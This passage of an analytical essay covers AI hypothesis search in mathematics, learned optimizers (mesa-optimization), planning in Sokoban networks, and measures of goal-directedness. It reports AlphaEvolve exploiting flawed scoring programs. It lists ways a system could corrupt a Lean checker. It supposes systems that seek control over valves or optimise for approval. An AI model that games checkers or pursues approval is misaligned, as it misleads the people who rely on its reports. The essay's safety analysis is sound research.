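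Some philosophers doubted that discovery has a method. Karl Popper held that logic applies to testing an idea, not to having one. Carl Hempel argued that theories often use concepts, such as the atom, that do not appear in the data they explain, so no mechanical rule could lead from the data to the theory. BACON is open to this objection because its programmers supplied distance and period and left out irrelevant facts such as the planets' colours.

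Simon replied in 1973 that a method of discovery need not guarantee success. A procedure that finds patterns in fewer tries than random search is a method, and people can judge how good it is. This seems to answer Popper but not Hempel, since a search can only find what its generator can express. A language model can write anything that appears in scientific prose, including definitions of new concepts, so Hempel's limit probably restricts it much less than it restricted BACON.

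### Systems built around a tester

Google built several systems that separate proposing answers from testing them. One, AlphaProof, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

| System | What proposes | What tests | What it found | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (2024) | A network that suggests proof steps, within a tree search | Lean | Proofs of three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad | Lean, then two mathematicians who marked the proofs |
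| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Gemini models that rewrite programs | A scoring program supplied by the user | A way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Anyone can check by multiplying out the formulas |
| AI co-scientist (2025) | Gemini agents that write and revise hypotheses | Other agents that criticise and rank them | Drug candidates for leukaemia, among other hypotheses | Biologists in laboratories |

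AlphaProof shows that direct and amortized optimization can improve each other. Its network learned from millions of formal problems. For the hardest olympiad problems, the system also generated variants of each problem and trained on them for up to three days. Each proof found by search became training data that made the next search easier. People had translated the olympiad problems into Lean beforehand, so the system did not have to interpret them.

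AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. It prompts Gemini to modify some of the best ones, then runs the new versions and stores them. In its first tests, on about 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in roughly three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. When the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues later tried it on 67 problems, it sometimes exploited flaws in a scoring program instead of solving the intended problem, and they had to tighten the scoring.

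The AI co-scientist has the weakest internal test, because other model calls judge its hypotheses and a model's opinion cannot establish that a drug works. Its best-known success was explaining how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis, that they use tails from different viruses to enter new hosts, matched an unpublished explanation from José Penadés's group at Imperial College London. *New Scientist* later reported that an earlier paper by the same group contained a key part of the answer. So the result looks more like Swanson's fish oil hypothesis than a new concept, although combining the pieces was still useful.

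### Olympiad proofs without a search program

A year after AlphaProof, general reasoning models outperformed it without Lean or a purpose-built search program. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points. It worked in plain text under the contestants' time limits, and three former medallists graded its proofs. A month earlier, Tao had said such problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time.

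This shows that a model can find difficult proofs without an external program to organise the search, but we don't know how much searching it did itself. OpenAI said the model used substantial computing power while answering, and The Decoder saw hints that it consisted of several agents. According to a summary in the Lean community's chat archive (2025), the model had about as much time as the students, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how much computation it did in that time. Google DeepMind was more open about its Gemini Deep Think model, which the olympiad's own coordinators gave the same score. It said the model explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them.

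Olympiad problems are also a weak test of the claim about open questions. Their setters know the solutions and choose problems that a talented student can solve in a few hours with known techniques.

### When "open" means that nobody looked

A better test needs problems that nobody has solved, but it can be hard to establish that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Finding existing solutions is valuable work for an oracle, but it doesn't require a new hypothesis.

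Partial versions of the same thing are harder to spot. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten long-standing problems and said there had been no progress on them for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than usual, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. This is recombination in the strict sense, which mathematicians also do.

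### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures success on open problems under controlled conditions. From the 652 open problems on his site, Bloom chose 68 statements that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, working alone with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. It could run commands, delegate work to copies of itself and consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline.

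The model could keep revising a proof until the checker accepted it, so this is a loop with an almost perfect checker. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 2 of the 68, while four other models solved none. The team made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, it solved five.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
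|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, each tried at least twice | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The two examples give fractions of 0.50 and 0.44, and the best construction known before 2026 gave about 0.22. Astra showed that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

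No single example could have refuted the conjecture, because every example is compatible with some smaller fraction. Astra needed a general construction, which it built from a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero. This is good evidence against the idea that a system can only return stored answers. It is weaker evidence that the construction contains a new idea. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, solutions to open problems often rearrange known techniques, and it can take experts some time to tell a rearrangement from a new idea.

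The six disproofs of problem 74 also use three distinct arguments, according to the authors' first, superficial reading. A model that had stored one answer would presumably have given the same argument each time. Repeated attempts clearly helped with problems 548 and 571, but 172 attempts at other problems produced nothing, as one would expect if those problems were beyond the model.

Elaborate tooling around the model may matter little. In a similar benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, agents with delegation tools or a library of papers did no better than a basic agent with minimal tools. Requiring proofs in Lean may also have hidden some successes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that an earlier OpenAI proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

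### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, a month after those results, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking". Almost all came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), which quotes Scientific American. The same model had earlier solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing.

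A model may follow several lines of thought in response to a single prompt. In 2025, OpenAI described the Pro setting of GPT-5 as using parallel computation, so three hours of Pro thinking may already include many simultaneous attempts. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a prompt line telling the model to resolve the problem even if it was open, while International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* relays a report that OpenAI had not published the prompts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many ideas the model tried and dropped before each proof.

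OpenAI also selected among problems, posing about 4,000 to the model and publishing the results it considered significant. If each family settled one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the thousands of failures too. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or ran against what experts believed. If so, part of the search was for questions, and the Erdős benchmark does not measure that.

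About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and found a Lean proof for only one. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, with some possibly serious errors among the rest.

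A Lean proof establishes that the formal statement is true, but people still have to check that the statement and the accompanying paper match. They apparently do not match in the Navier–Stokes case, where Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code proves the result differently from the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution.

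Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. The comparison with Astra is rough, since OpenAI's model did not have to finish each proof in Lean within a $300 budget. But using a better model led to a much larger gain than giving Astra more attempts.

### Where earlier work runs out

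Later in October, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, and had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving that it is mathematically sound is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean statement corresponds to the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Its members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI had not released.

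The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says that Balaban's programme faced no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban might have finished it by the 1990s. For the other half of the problem, the mass gap, he sees no comparable earlier work to build on and guesses that a solution is far off.

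Witten's distinction is close to Millidge's. A model can complete a long but workable approach that people have left unfinished, but it has much less to extend when nobody has found an approach. This is only a guess, and expert guesses of this kind have held up poorly since 2025. If a model settled the mass gap problem without substantial help from earlier work, that would be much stronger evidence against Millidge's limit than any result so far.

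Open questions therefore seem to require hypothesis search in the sense of generating and testing ideas, but not a separate search program built by engineers. The successful systems all tried and discarded possibilities, or at least had ample opportunity to. In the newest ones, most of this happens within the model's own reasoning.

### Searching for truths and searching for effects

A system can generate thousands of hypotheses and still be like the theorem prover, which has no reason to steer its readers. This is less clear if the system can affect its checker, because a search for whatever the checker accepts covers ways of corrupting the checker as well as honest proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom list several ways to corrupt it, including redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial and running code that alters the verdict while Lean compiles the file. They block these by compiling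 each submission in a sealed environment without a network connection and then checking the proof again from scratch. So even in pure mathematics, a system that can run commands needs to be isolated.

Experiments join the two searches by design. A common way to score an experiment $e$ is by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis $h$:

$$G(e) = H(h) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\,H(h \mid o, e)\,\right],$$

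where $o$ is the outcome and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the town council asks why its water use has risen, and a leak and a set of new swimming pools are equally likely causes, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Reading last year's bills would shift the odds to 70:30 one way or the other, which gains about 0.12 bits. Shutting off one district after another for a night would settle the matter and gain the full bit.

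The score favours the shut-off by about eight to one. It omits the hospital in one of the districts, although the system's only goal is a true answer to the council's question. The system ranks actions by their effects on the world, and more control over the valves would improve its answers. This is also why a developer could reasonably trust a system to search for proofs but not to choose and run its own experiments.

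In the AI co-scientist's tests, people decided which hypotheses to pursue and did the laboratory work themselves. A council engineer could likewise read the proposal, see the hospital on the map and choose the bills. If the council connected the system directly to the valves, the system would act on its score alone, which would not account for the hospital unless someone had added it.

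## Whether training on harder questions produces one unified search

Developers did not program the newest reasoning models to search, so any searching they do within their own reasoning must have come from training. Critics of the hopeful argument expected something like this. They argue that as developers train a network on harder and more varied questions, it gains more from one general search method than from another rule for each case. If they are right, a system that answers hard questions well will not remain a bag of heuristics for long.

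Evidence that training on harder questions produces search does not establish that the search is unified, or that its objective concerns the world. A network could learn to search but use different searches for chess and chemistry. It could also use one search for everything and still look only for correct answers.

### The case for a learned optimizer

The standard version of the argument comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so 10 bits pick out one option in 1,024. They assume that doing well at a task takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's rules, or the network can supply them by searching when a case arrives.

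Suppose a task comes in $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour, and that training supplies $P$ bits in total. Teaching the network to apply $x$ bits of optimization of its own uses up $f(x)$ of them. Training has to spread the rest over all $N$ situations, whereas the network can spend its $x$ bits on whichever situation it is in. Training should then favour the value

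$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x ,$$

as long as $f(x)$ does not exceed $P$.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify $f$, so this example uses an invented one. Let $P = 1{,}000$, and suppose $c$ bits of training produce a learned optimizer worth $10\ln(1+c)$ bits, so that the first bits of training add the most. Then $f(x) = e^{x/10} - 1$, and the best choice is $x^{*} = 10\ln(10N)$.

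| Kinds of situation | Training spent on the learned optimizer | Bits per situation from the network's own search | Bits per situation from tuned rules | Total | Total with tuned rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 23 | 991 | 1,014 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 49 | 39 | 190 | 229 | 200 |
| 50 | 499 | 62 | 10 | 72 | 20 |
| 100 | 999 | 69 | Under 1 | 69 | 10 |

Tuned rules still supply most of the total with five kinds of situation, but with 50, the network's own search supplies 86% of it. Hubinger and colleagues see the same shift in evolution, where animals with brains, unlike plants, can work out what to do in conditions their ancestors never met.

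The formula accounts for the variety of situations but not for difficulty, which sets the minimum number of bits a task needs. With 50 kinds of situation, rules alone supply 20 bits for each. That is enough for a task that needs 15 bits, but a network that does well on a task that needs 40 must be getting bits from somewhere else.

Much depends on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If the 50 kinds fall into five families, and a rule tuned for one member works for the whole family, training only has to divide its bits among five. The network's own search then supplies 39 of 229 bits, instead of 62 of 72. Hubinger and colleagues call theirs a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also guessed that a simple reinforcement learner that played chess well would have to learn something like a tree search. Chess transformers, which learned in a different way, now play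 at master level, although researchers have found little sign of a general tree search in such networks. The most likely reason is that chess positions have a lot in common.

Training may also produce a general search because it tends to produce simpler functions, and a procedure for finding answers can be much shorter than a list of them. A route through a maze with 10,000 three-way junctions takes about 2,000 bytes to write down, but a program that can solve any maze fits in a few hundred. Strong enough pressure for compactness could therefore produce a general maze solver even if the training data contained only one maze. The same pressure would not produce a search for tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules, or in a classifier trained on random noise, which has no pattern to compress.

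Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make learned optimizers less likely by training many separate systems on narrow tasks, as Drexler proposed. A general assistant is instead a single system trained on many tasks. Their argument mostly concerns reinforcement learning, but a commenter on the forum version noted that an oracle trained only to predict could also become a learned optimizer if its data were varied enough.

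### What search costs when the system answers

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov objects that the compactness argument measures a program by its length and ignores how long it takes to run. Programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive. Training instead fixes the amount of computation and looks for the weights that give the best result within it. Vendrov gives the example of a network with 50 consecutive steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, or 5 billion in all.

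If this network has to make ten decisions in a row, with three choices each time, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible sequences. A network that examined them all could use only about 85,000 operations on each, whereas a set of well-tuned rules could use all 5 billion to judge the current position. The safety researcher Rohin Shah made the same objection. He thought that search is computationally inefficient compared with heuristics, and that developers would select strongly for efficiency.

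Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to favor heuristics worked out during training. They also noted that training changes the weights a little at a time, and each change has to help more or less immediately. Part of a search algorithm may not help at all, so training might never reach a complete one.

Vendrov's objection applies to search but not to control, so training might still produce something like a very elaborate thermostat. He also allows that search may outperform rules where there are no regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. He adds that evolution had to encode the brain's design in a genome, which favours compact designs, and current training has no such bottleneck. The human example is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems.

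The figure of 59,049 lines is based on the crudest kind of search. John Wentworth, whose version of the compactness argument Vendrov was attacking, replied that by search he meant any procedure that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Good procedures of this kind examine few candidates. People working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov answered that a person who considers perhaps a few dozen possibilities is not doing much search. Much of this disagreement is about words, but it shows that using one unified procedure is different from comparing many candidates. Wentworth's procedure could be fully unified while comparing hardly any candidates, and a network could compare thousands of chess lines with a routine that is useless for anything else.

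Developers have since become willing to pay for long computations. Reasoning models write many pages before they answer, and they may work for hours on hard problems. One critic called Shah's objection ironic given OpenAI's first reasoning models, since the whole industry was now excited about an expensive way of trying and rejecting ideas. Shah stood by his objection. He had long expected the first powerful AIs to be expensive to run, and he saw a large difference between getting better answers by thinking longer and having an explicit goal inside the network that somebody could replace to redirect the search. His distinction seems sound, but the prediction that efficiency would keep search out of these systems now holds, if at all, only for a single forward pass.

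### Learned planning in Sokoban

The puzzle game Sokoban provides one of the clearest examples of planning that arose from training alone. The player pushes four boxes onto four target squares on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

Several researchers have studied a small network of the same design that plays this game. It keeps a memory from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move. It learns by reinforcement, without a built-in model of the rules or a search program. In one version, it loses 0.1 points of reward for every step and gains 1 for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

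Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's memory which way it would push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one.

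To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the boxes. They then edited the network's memory to mark the squares on the short route as ones the player would never enter, and to add the direction of the long route at its start. With edits to the last layer, the player took the long route and finished the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to the route of a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random ones. The routes also became more accurate when the network had to stand still for the first five steps, which gave it extra time to compute. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from this extra time only once the routes were readable in its memory.

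In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted the network's box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles before making a push that it can't undo. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the walking gives it time to plan. The network wasn't rewarded directly for planning, but six extra steps lose only 0.6 points and finishing earns 10, so the detour improves its expected score if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points.

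It is less clear that the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They did not find the network holding several plans at once or estimating how good a plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of the mechanism. Parts of the network's memory each stand for movement in one direction. Learned weights extend a route one square at a time, turning only when the way ahead is blocked. Obstacles receive negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can emerge. Where routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Each step looks like a local rule, but together they extend, test and discard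 routes, which is most of what a search does. When Taufeeque and colleagues switched off the memory that held the routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they switched off the rest of the memory, and by 41.3% when they switched off a random part of the route memory the same size as the rest.

The planner generalizes within its game. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls. But those weights encode how things move on a Sokoban grid, so they would not help with a question about chemistry. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of the same design that played a different game, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The Sokoban results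 therefore support the claim that reinforcement can produce planning, but they provide almost no evidence for a unified search.

### Harder examples that teach a shortcut

Language models are transformers, which lack the Sokoban network's looping design. A simple way to test whether they can learn to search is to give them a set of points joined by one-way links and ask for the next step on a path from a start to a goal. For example, suppose the links are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. The answer is 3, because 3 leads to 6 while 4 leads only to 1. Finding it requires looking two steps ahead.

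*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on hundreds of millions of such puzzles. Randomly generated puzzles rarely require looking far ahead, and a model trained on them scored 93% when it had to look four steps ahead but 26% at five. The researchers then balanced the depths in the training puzzles and removed the clues that a shortcut could exploit, and a model trained on these puzzles scored at least 96% at every depth up to 20. A model trained on depths of up to 12 could still solve puzzles at depths 13 and 14 but scored 53% at 17.

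Saparov and colleagues traced how the successful models searched. For each point, the model stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer has recorded that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next can record that 1 leads to 5. A set can double in size with every layer, so six layers could multiply it by 64. This also weakens the objection about how much computation search takes. Many of the 59,049 lines in the earlier example might pass through the same positions, and a network that merges them doesn't have to follow each one separately.

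However, with model size fixed, the chance that a training run succeeded became tiny as the graphs grew towards 50 points. On graphs of up to 31 points, models with 60 million parameters did not consistently need less training to learn the method than models with under a million. Letting the models write out the search one step at a time made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled with larger graphs. These were small models trained from scratch on a single kind of puzzle, and Saparov and colleagues say that using much larger models or training on a graded sequence of puzzles might work better.

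Harder examples can even push a network away from search. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, study the simpler question of whether two points are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can answer it exactly when any two connected points in the graph are at most $3^L$ links apart (9 links for two layers, 27 for three). The model learns the exact method from training graphs within this limit, but from graphs beyond it, it learns a heuristic based on how many links each point has, like guessing that two towns are connected because both have many roads. Standard transformers also learned the exact method when trained only on graphs within the limit.

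Researchers also have to be careful when interpreting success. According to *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned to tell almost perfectly whether points on grids were connected, but they did not generalize to new cases when the graphs were separate chains. One suggested explanation is that a network can give the points of a grid positions in a simple space and infer connections from those positions. If so, a network could score well on grids without following any links.

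The model of Hubinger and colleagues needs an amendment for such cases. They mention in a footnote that the network's limited computation caps its own optimization, but the table above ignores this limit. If the task requires more search than fits into a forward pass, training again has to get the missing bits from rules, however hard or varied the questions are. Harder questions therefore favour search up to the network's limit and can favour heuristics beyond it.

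### Reasoning learned from checkable questions

A model can search further when it writes out its reasoning, because this spreads the work over many forward passes. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues showed in *Stream of Search* (2024) that a language model can learn to search this way from examples. They had simple search programs play Countdown, a game of combining several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and write out their attempts, including dead ends and backtracking. A model trained on these records searched 25% more accurately than one trained only on the best path to each solution. After further training that rewarded correct solutions, the models solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs could solve.

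The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied much less of the searching style than the researchers in that experiment did. In January 2025 it described an early version of its DeepSeek-R1 model, made by taking a model that had only learned to predict text and training it by reinforcement on questions with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and the output had the required format, and the training included no worked examples of reasoning. The model's outputs grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. Its success rate on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Bush and colleagues compare these "aha moments" with the way the Sokoban network revises its routes. DeepSeek also tried guiding the model with a programmed tree search, but gave up because the method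 was hard to scale. Later models reason for much longer, including the one behind OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026.

Reinforcement can have this effect even if nobody rewards search itself. The formula from the study of sycophancy, in which training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, shows why. Suppose a model answers directly 95% of the time, and the other 5% of the time it tries an approach, checks it and backtracks if necessary. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta = 4$.

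| Question | Direct answers that are right | Answers with backtracking that are right | Share with backtracking after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Moderate | 30% | 60% | 9% |
| Hard | 1% | 20% | 29% |
| Out of reach | 0% | 0% | 5% |

On easy questions, backtracking hardly improves the answer, so training leaves it about as rare as before. On hard questions, backtracking is 20 times as likely to succeed as answering without it, and training makes it nearly six times as common. Where neither method ever succeeds, no answer earns a reward, so training changes nothing. Training therefore promotes backtracking most on questions that are hard for the model but within its reach, which resembles what Ye and colleagues found for graphs. In a real network, the answers to different questions depend on the same weights, so a habit rewarded on hard questions can spread to others.

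### One procedure or several habits

Studies of smaller models suggest that this reasoning has separable parts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits, namely checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Given the same reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B, which already showed these habits, improved greatly, while Llama-3.2-3B soon stopped improving. When the researchers showed Llama examples of the habits before reinforcement learning, it matched or overtook Qwen. Examples that contained the habits but ended in wrong solutions worked about as well as correct ones.

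Reinforcement here seems to have strengthened habits the models had already picked up, probably from text in which people check their own work. The success of wrong examples also shows that these habits don't depend much on knowing the answer, so a model can learn to look for mistakes as a general routine.

Other results also point to selection among existing abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better when they had only a few tries per question, but with very many tries, the original models caught up and often solved more. This would be expected if training had mostly made good lines of reasoning more likely, so that a single try does what used to take an outer loop many samples, rather than creating a new ability. OpenAI's recent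 mathematical results suggest that this finding may not extend to much larger models with far more training, though outsiders can't compare those models with their original versions.

The traces are also much less orderly than a search algorithm such as a shortest-path program, which never explores the same town twice. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by Sara Marjanović and colleagues, reports that the model keeps returning to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored, which hinders it from trying new ones. The study also reports that beyond a certain length, more reasoning can make the model's answers worse. However, written traces are imperfect evidence of how a model reasons.

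However, unlike the Sokoban network's weights, checking and backtracking work in arithmetic, programming and logic puzzles, and nobody needs to teach them again for each subject. The judgement that a step has gone wrong does vary by subject. In the experiments with loops, combinations of model judges that chose well among answers in mathematics did much worse on difficult science questions. A model might therefore have one general routine for trying and discarding ideas, with thousands of local rules that propose and rate them. A reader of Vendrov's post expected a mixture of this kind, in which a network learns a great many heuristics about what usually works and a much more efficient search that uses them.

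This is the best description for now, but the evidence is also consistent with others. A stricter test would use reinforcement learning to train a model on one subject and measure the effect on distant ones. Gains should carry over widely if the model relies mainly on a single search procedure. If it relies mainly on local judgement, gains should shrink as the subjects get more distant, and performance on some might even fall, as a network's ordinary chess play did after training on chess puzzles.

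### What the search looks for

A network that searches has to choose among its candidates by some criterion. In an interview on AXRP, Hubinger argued that this criterion becomes "an objective of sorts", since so much selection goes into satisfying it. This step from search to goals is weaker than it looks. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they only assume search brings a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The Sokoban network illustrates this uncertainty, because it plans well but researchers could not find where it rates its plans.

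An objective may be clear and still concern only the answer, like that of a theorem prover. But the criterion a system learns can differ from the one its developers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the door, or it might skilfully navigate to something red. Similarly, if a program checks a model's answers during training, the model could learn to look for correct answers or for answers that the checker accepts. These two criteria agree as long as the checker makes no mistakes, and nobody could tell from the model's training scores which one it had learned.

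Hubinger and colleagues also describe how a network could learn to optimize without training on hard questions. Predicting what people do may require something like their deliberation, including their motives, and a network that can reason about optimizers could reuse the same machinery to optimize. A question-answering system is under this pressure from the start because it learns from text that people wrote. Representing someone's goal is far from pursuing it, but a system that can already represent goals would need less further training to pursue one.

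Later training matters because developers usually also reward the same model for conversations that people rate highly. Suppose a model has learned from working on proofs to draft an answer, look for flaws and try again. When a town council asks whether its plan to fit water meters is sound, the model could use that routine to look for errors in the plan. If ratings have taught it to treat the mayor's displeasure as a flaw, it could use the same routine to find the reply she will like best.

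So whether the search is unified matters a great deal for safety, even if each part of the training looks harmless. An assistant with separate rules is only about as good at winning approval as its training on approval has made it, whereas one with a general search could use everything it learned from hard problems to please its reader. It would do so only if approval had become part of what it searches for, and training on checkable answers alone does little to cause that.

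## What measurements say about goal-directedness in language models

It is hard to tell from a model's internals whether approval has become part of what it searches for. Researchers could not find where even the small Sokoban network rates its plans, and language models are far larger. Several groups have instead measured goals by comparing a system's behavior with what it would do if it pursued a particular goal. This comparison works the same way whether the system searches or relies on a bag of heuristics.

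### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned the predictive sense of goal-directedness into a number. The tester picks some decisions that the system makes and an outcome that it might be pursuing. An agent pursuing that outcome could be skilled or clumsy, so the method considers every possible level of success and finds the most random behaviour that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. The tester then takes whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real system, and subtracts the score of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely:

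$$\max_{\pi^{*}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{D} \left( \ln \pi^{*}(D) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D} \right)\right]$$

Here $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $n_D$ is the number of options in each, and $\pi^{*}(D)$ is the probability, under the goal-pursuing behaviour, of the option the system chose. The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The most random behaviour with that success rate also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on, and no other behaviour in the set predicts the mouse better. The score is

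$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 .$$

| Chance of going towards the cheese | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores the same as one that seeks it 80% of the time, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They note that adding a minus sign to worse-than-random scores would separate the two.

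A score of 0.19 measures the evidence from one decision. On average, each decision multiplies the odds that the mouse seeks cheese rather than wanders by about 1.2. Ten decisions multiply the odds by about 7, and 24 decisions by about 100.

Success is also weaker evidence of goal-directedness when the goal is easy. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal players in a small grid world. The goal-directedness score for the true goal fell as the target grew from one square to four, because more routes would have reached it anyway. The score is always zero for an outcome the system cannot affect.

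How goal-directed a system measures depends heavily on which outcome the tester picks. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, since some utility function rewards exactly those outputs. We therefore learn very little by measuring a language model against the text it writes. The tester has to look at something the text influences, such as what the reader believes or does afterwards.

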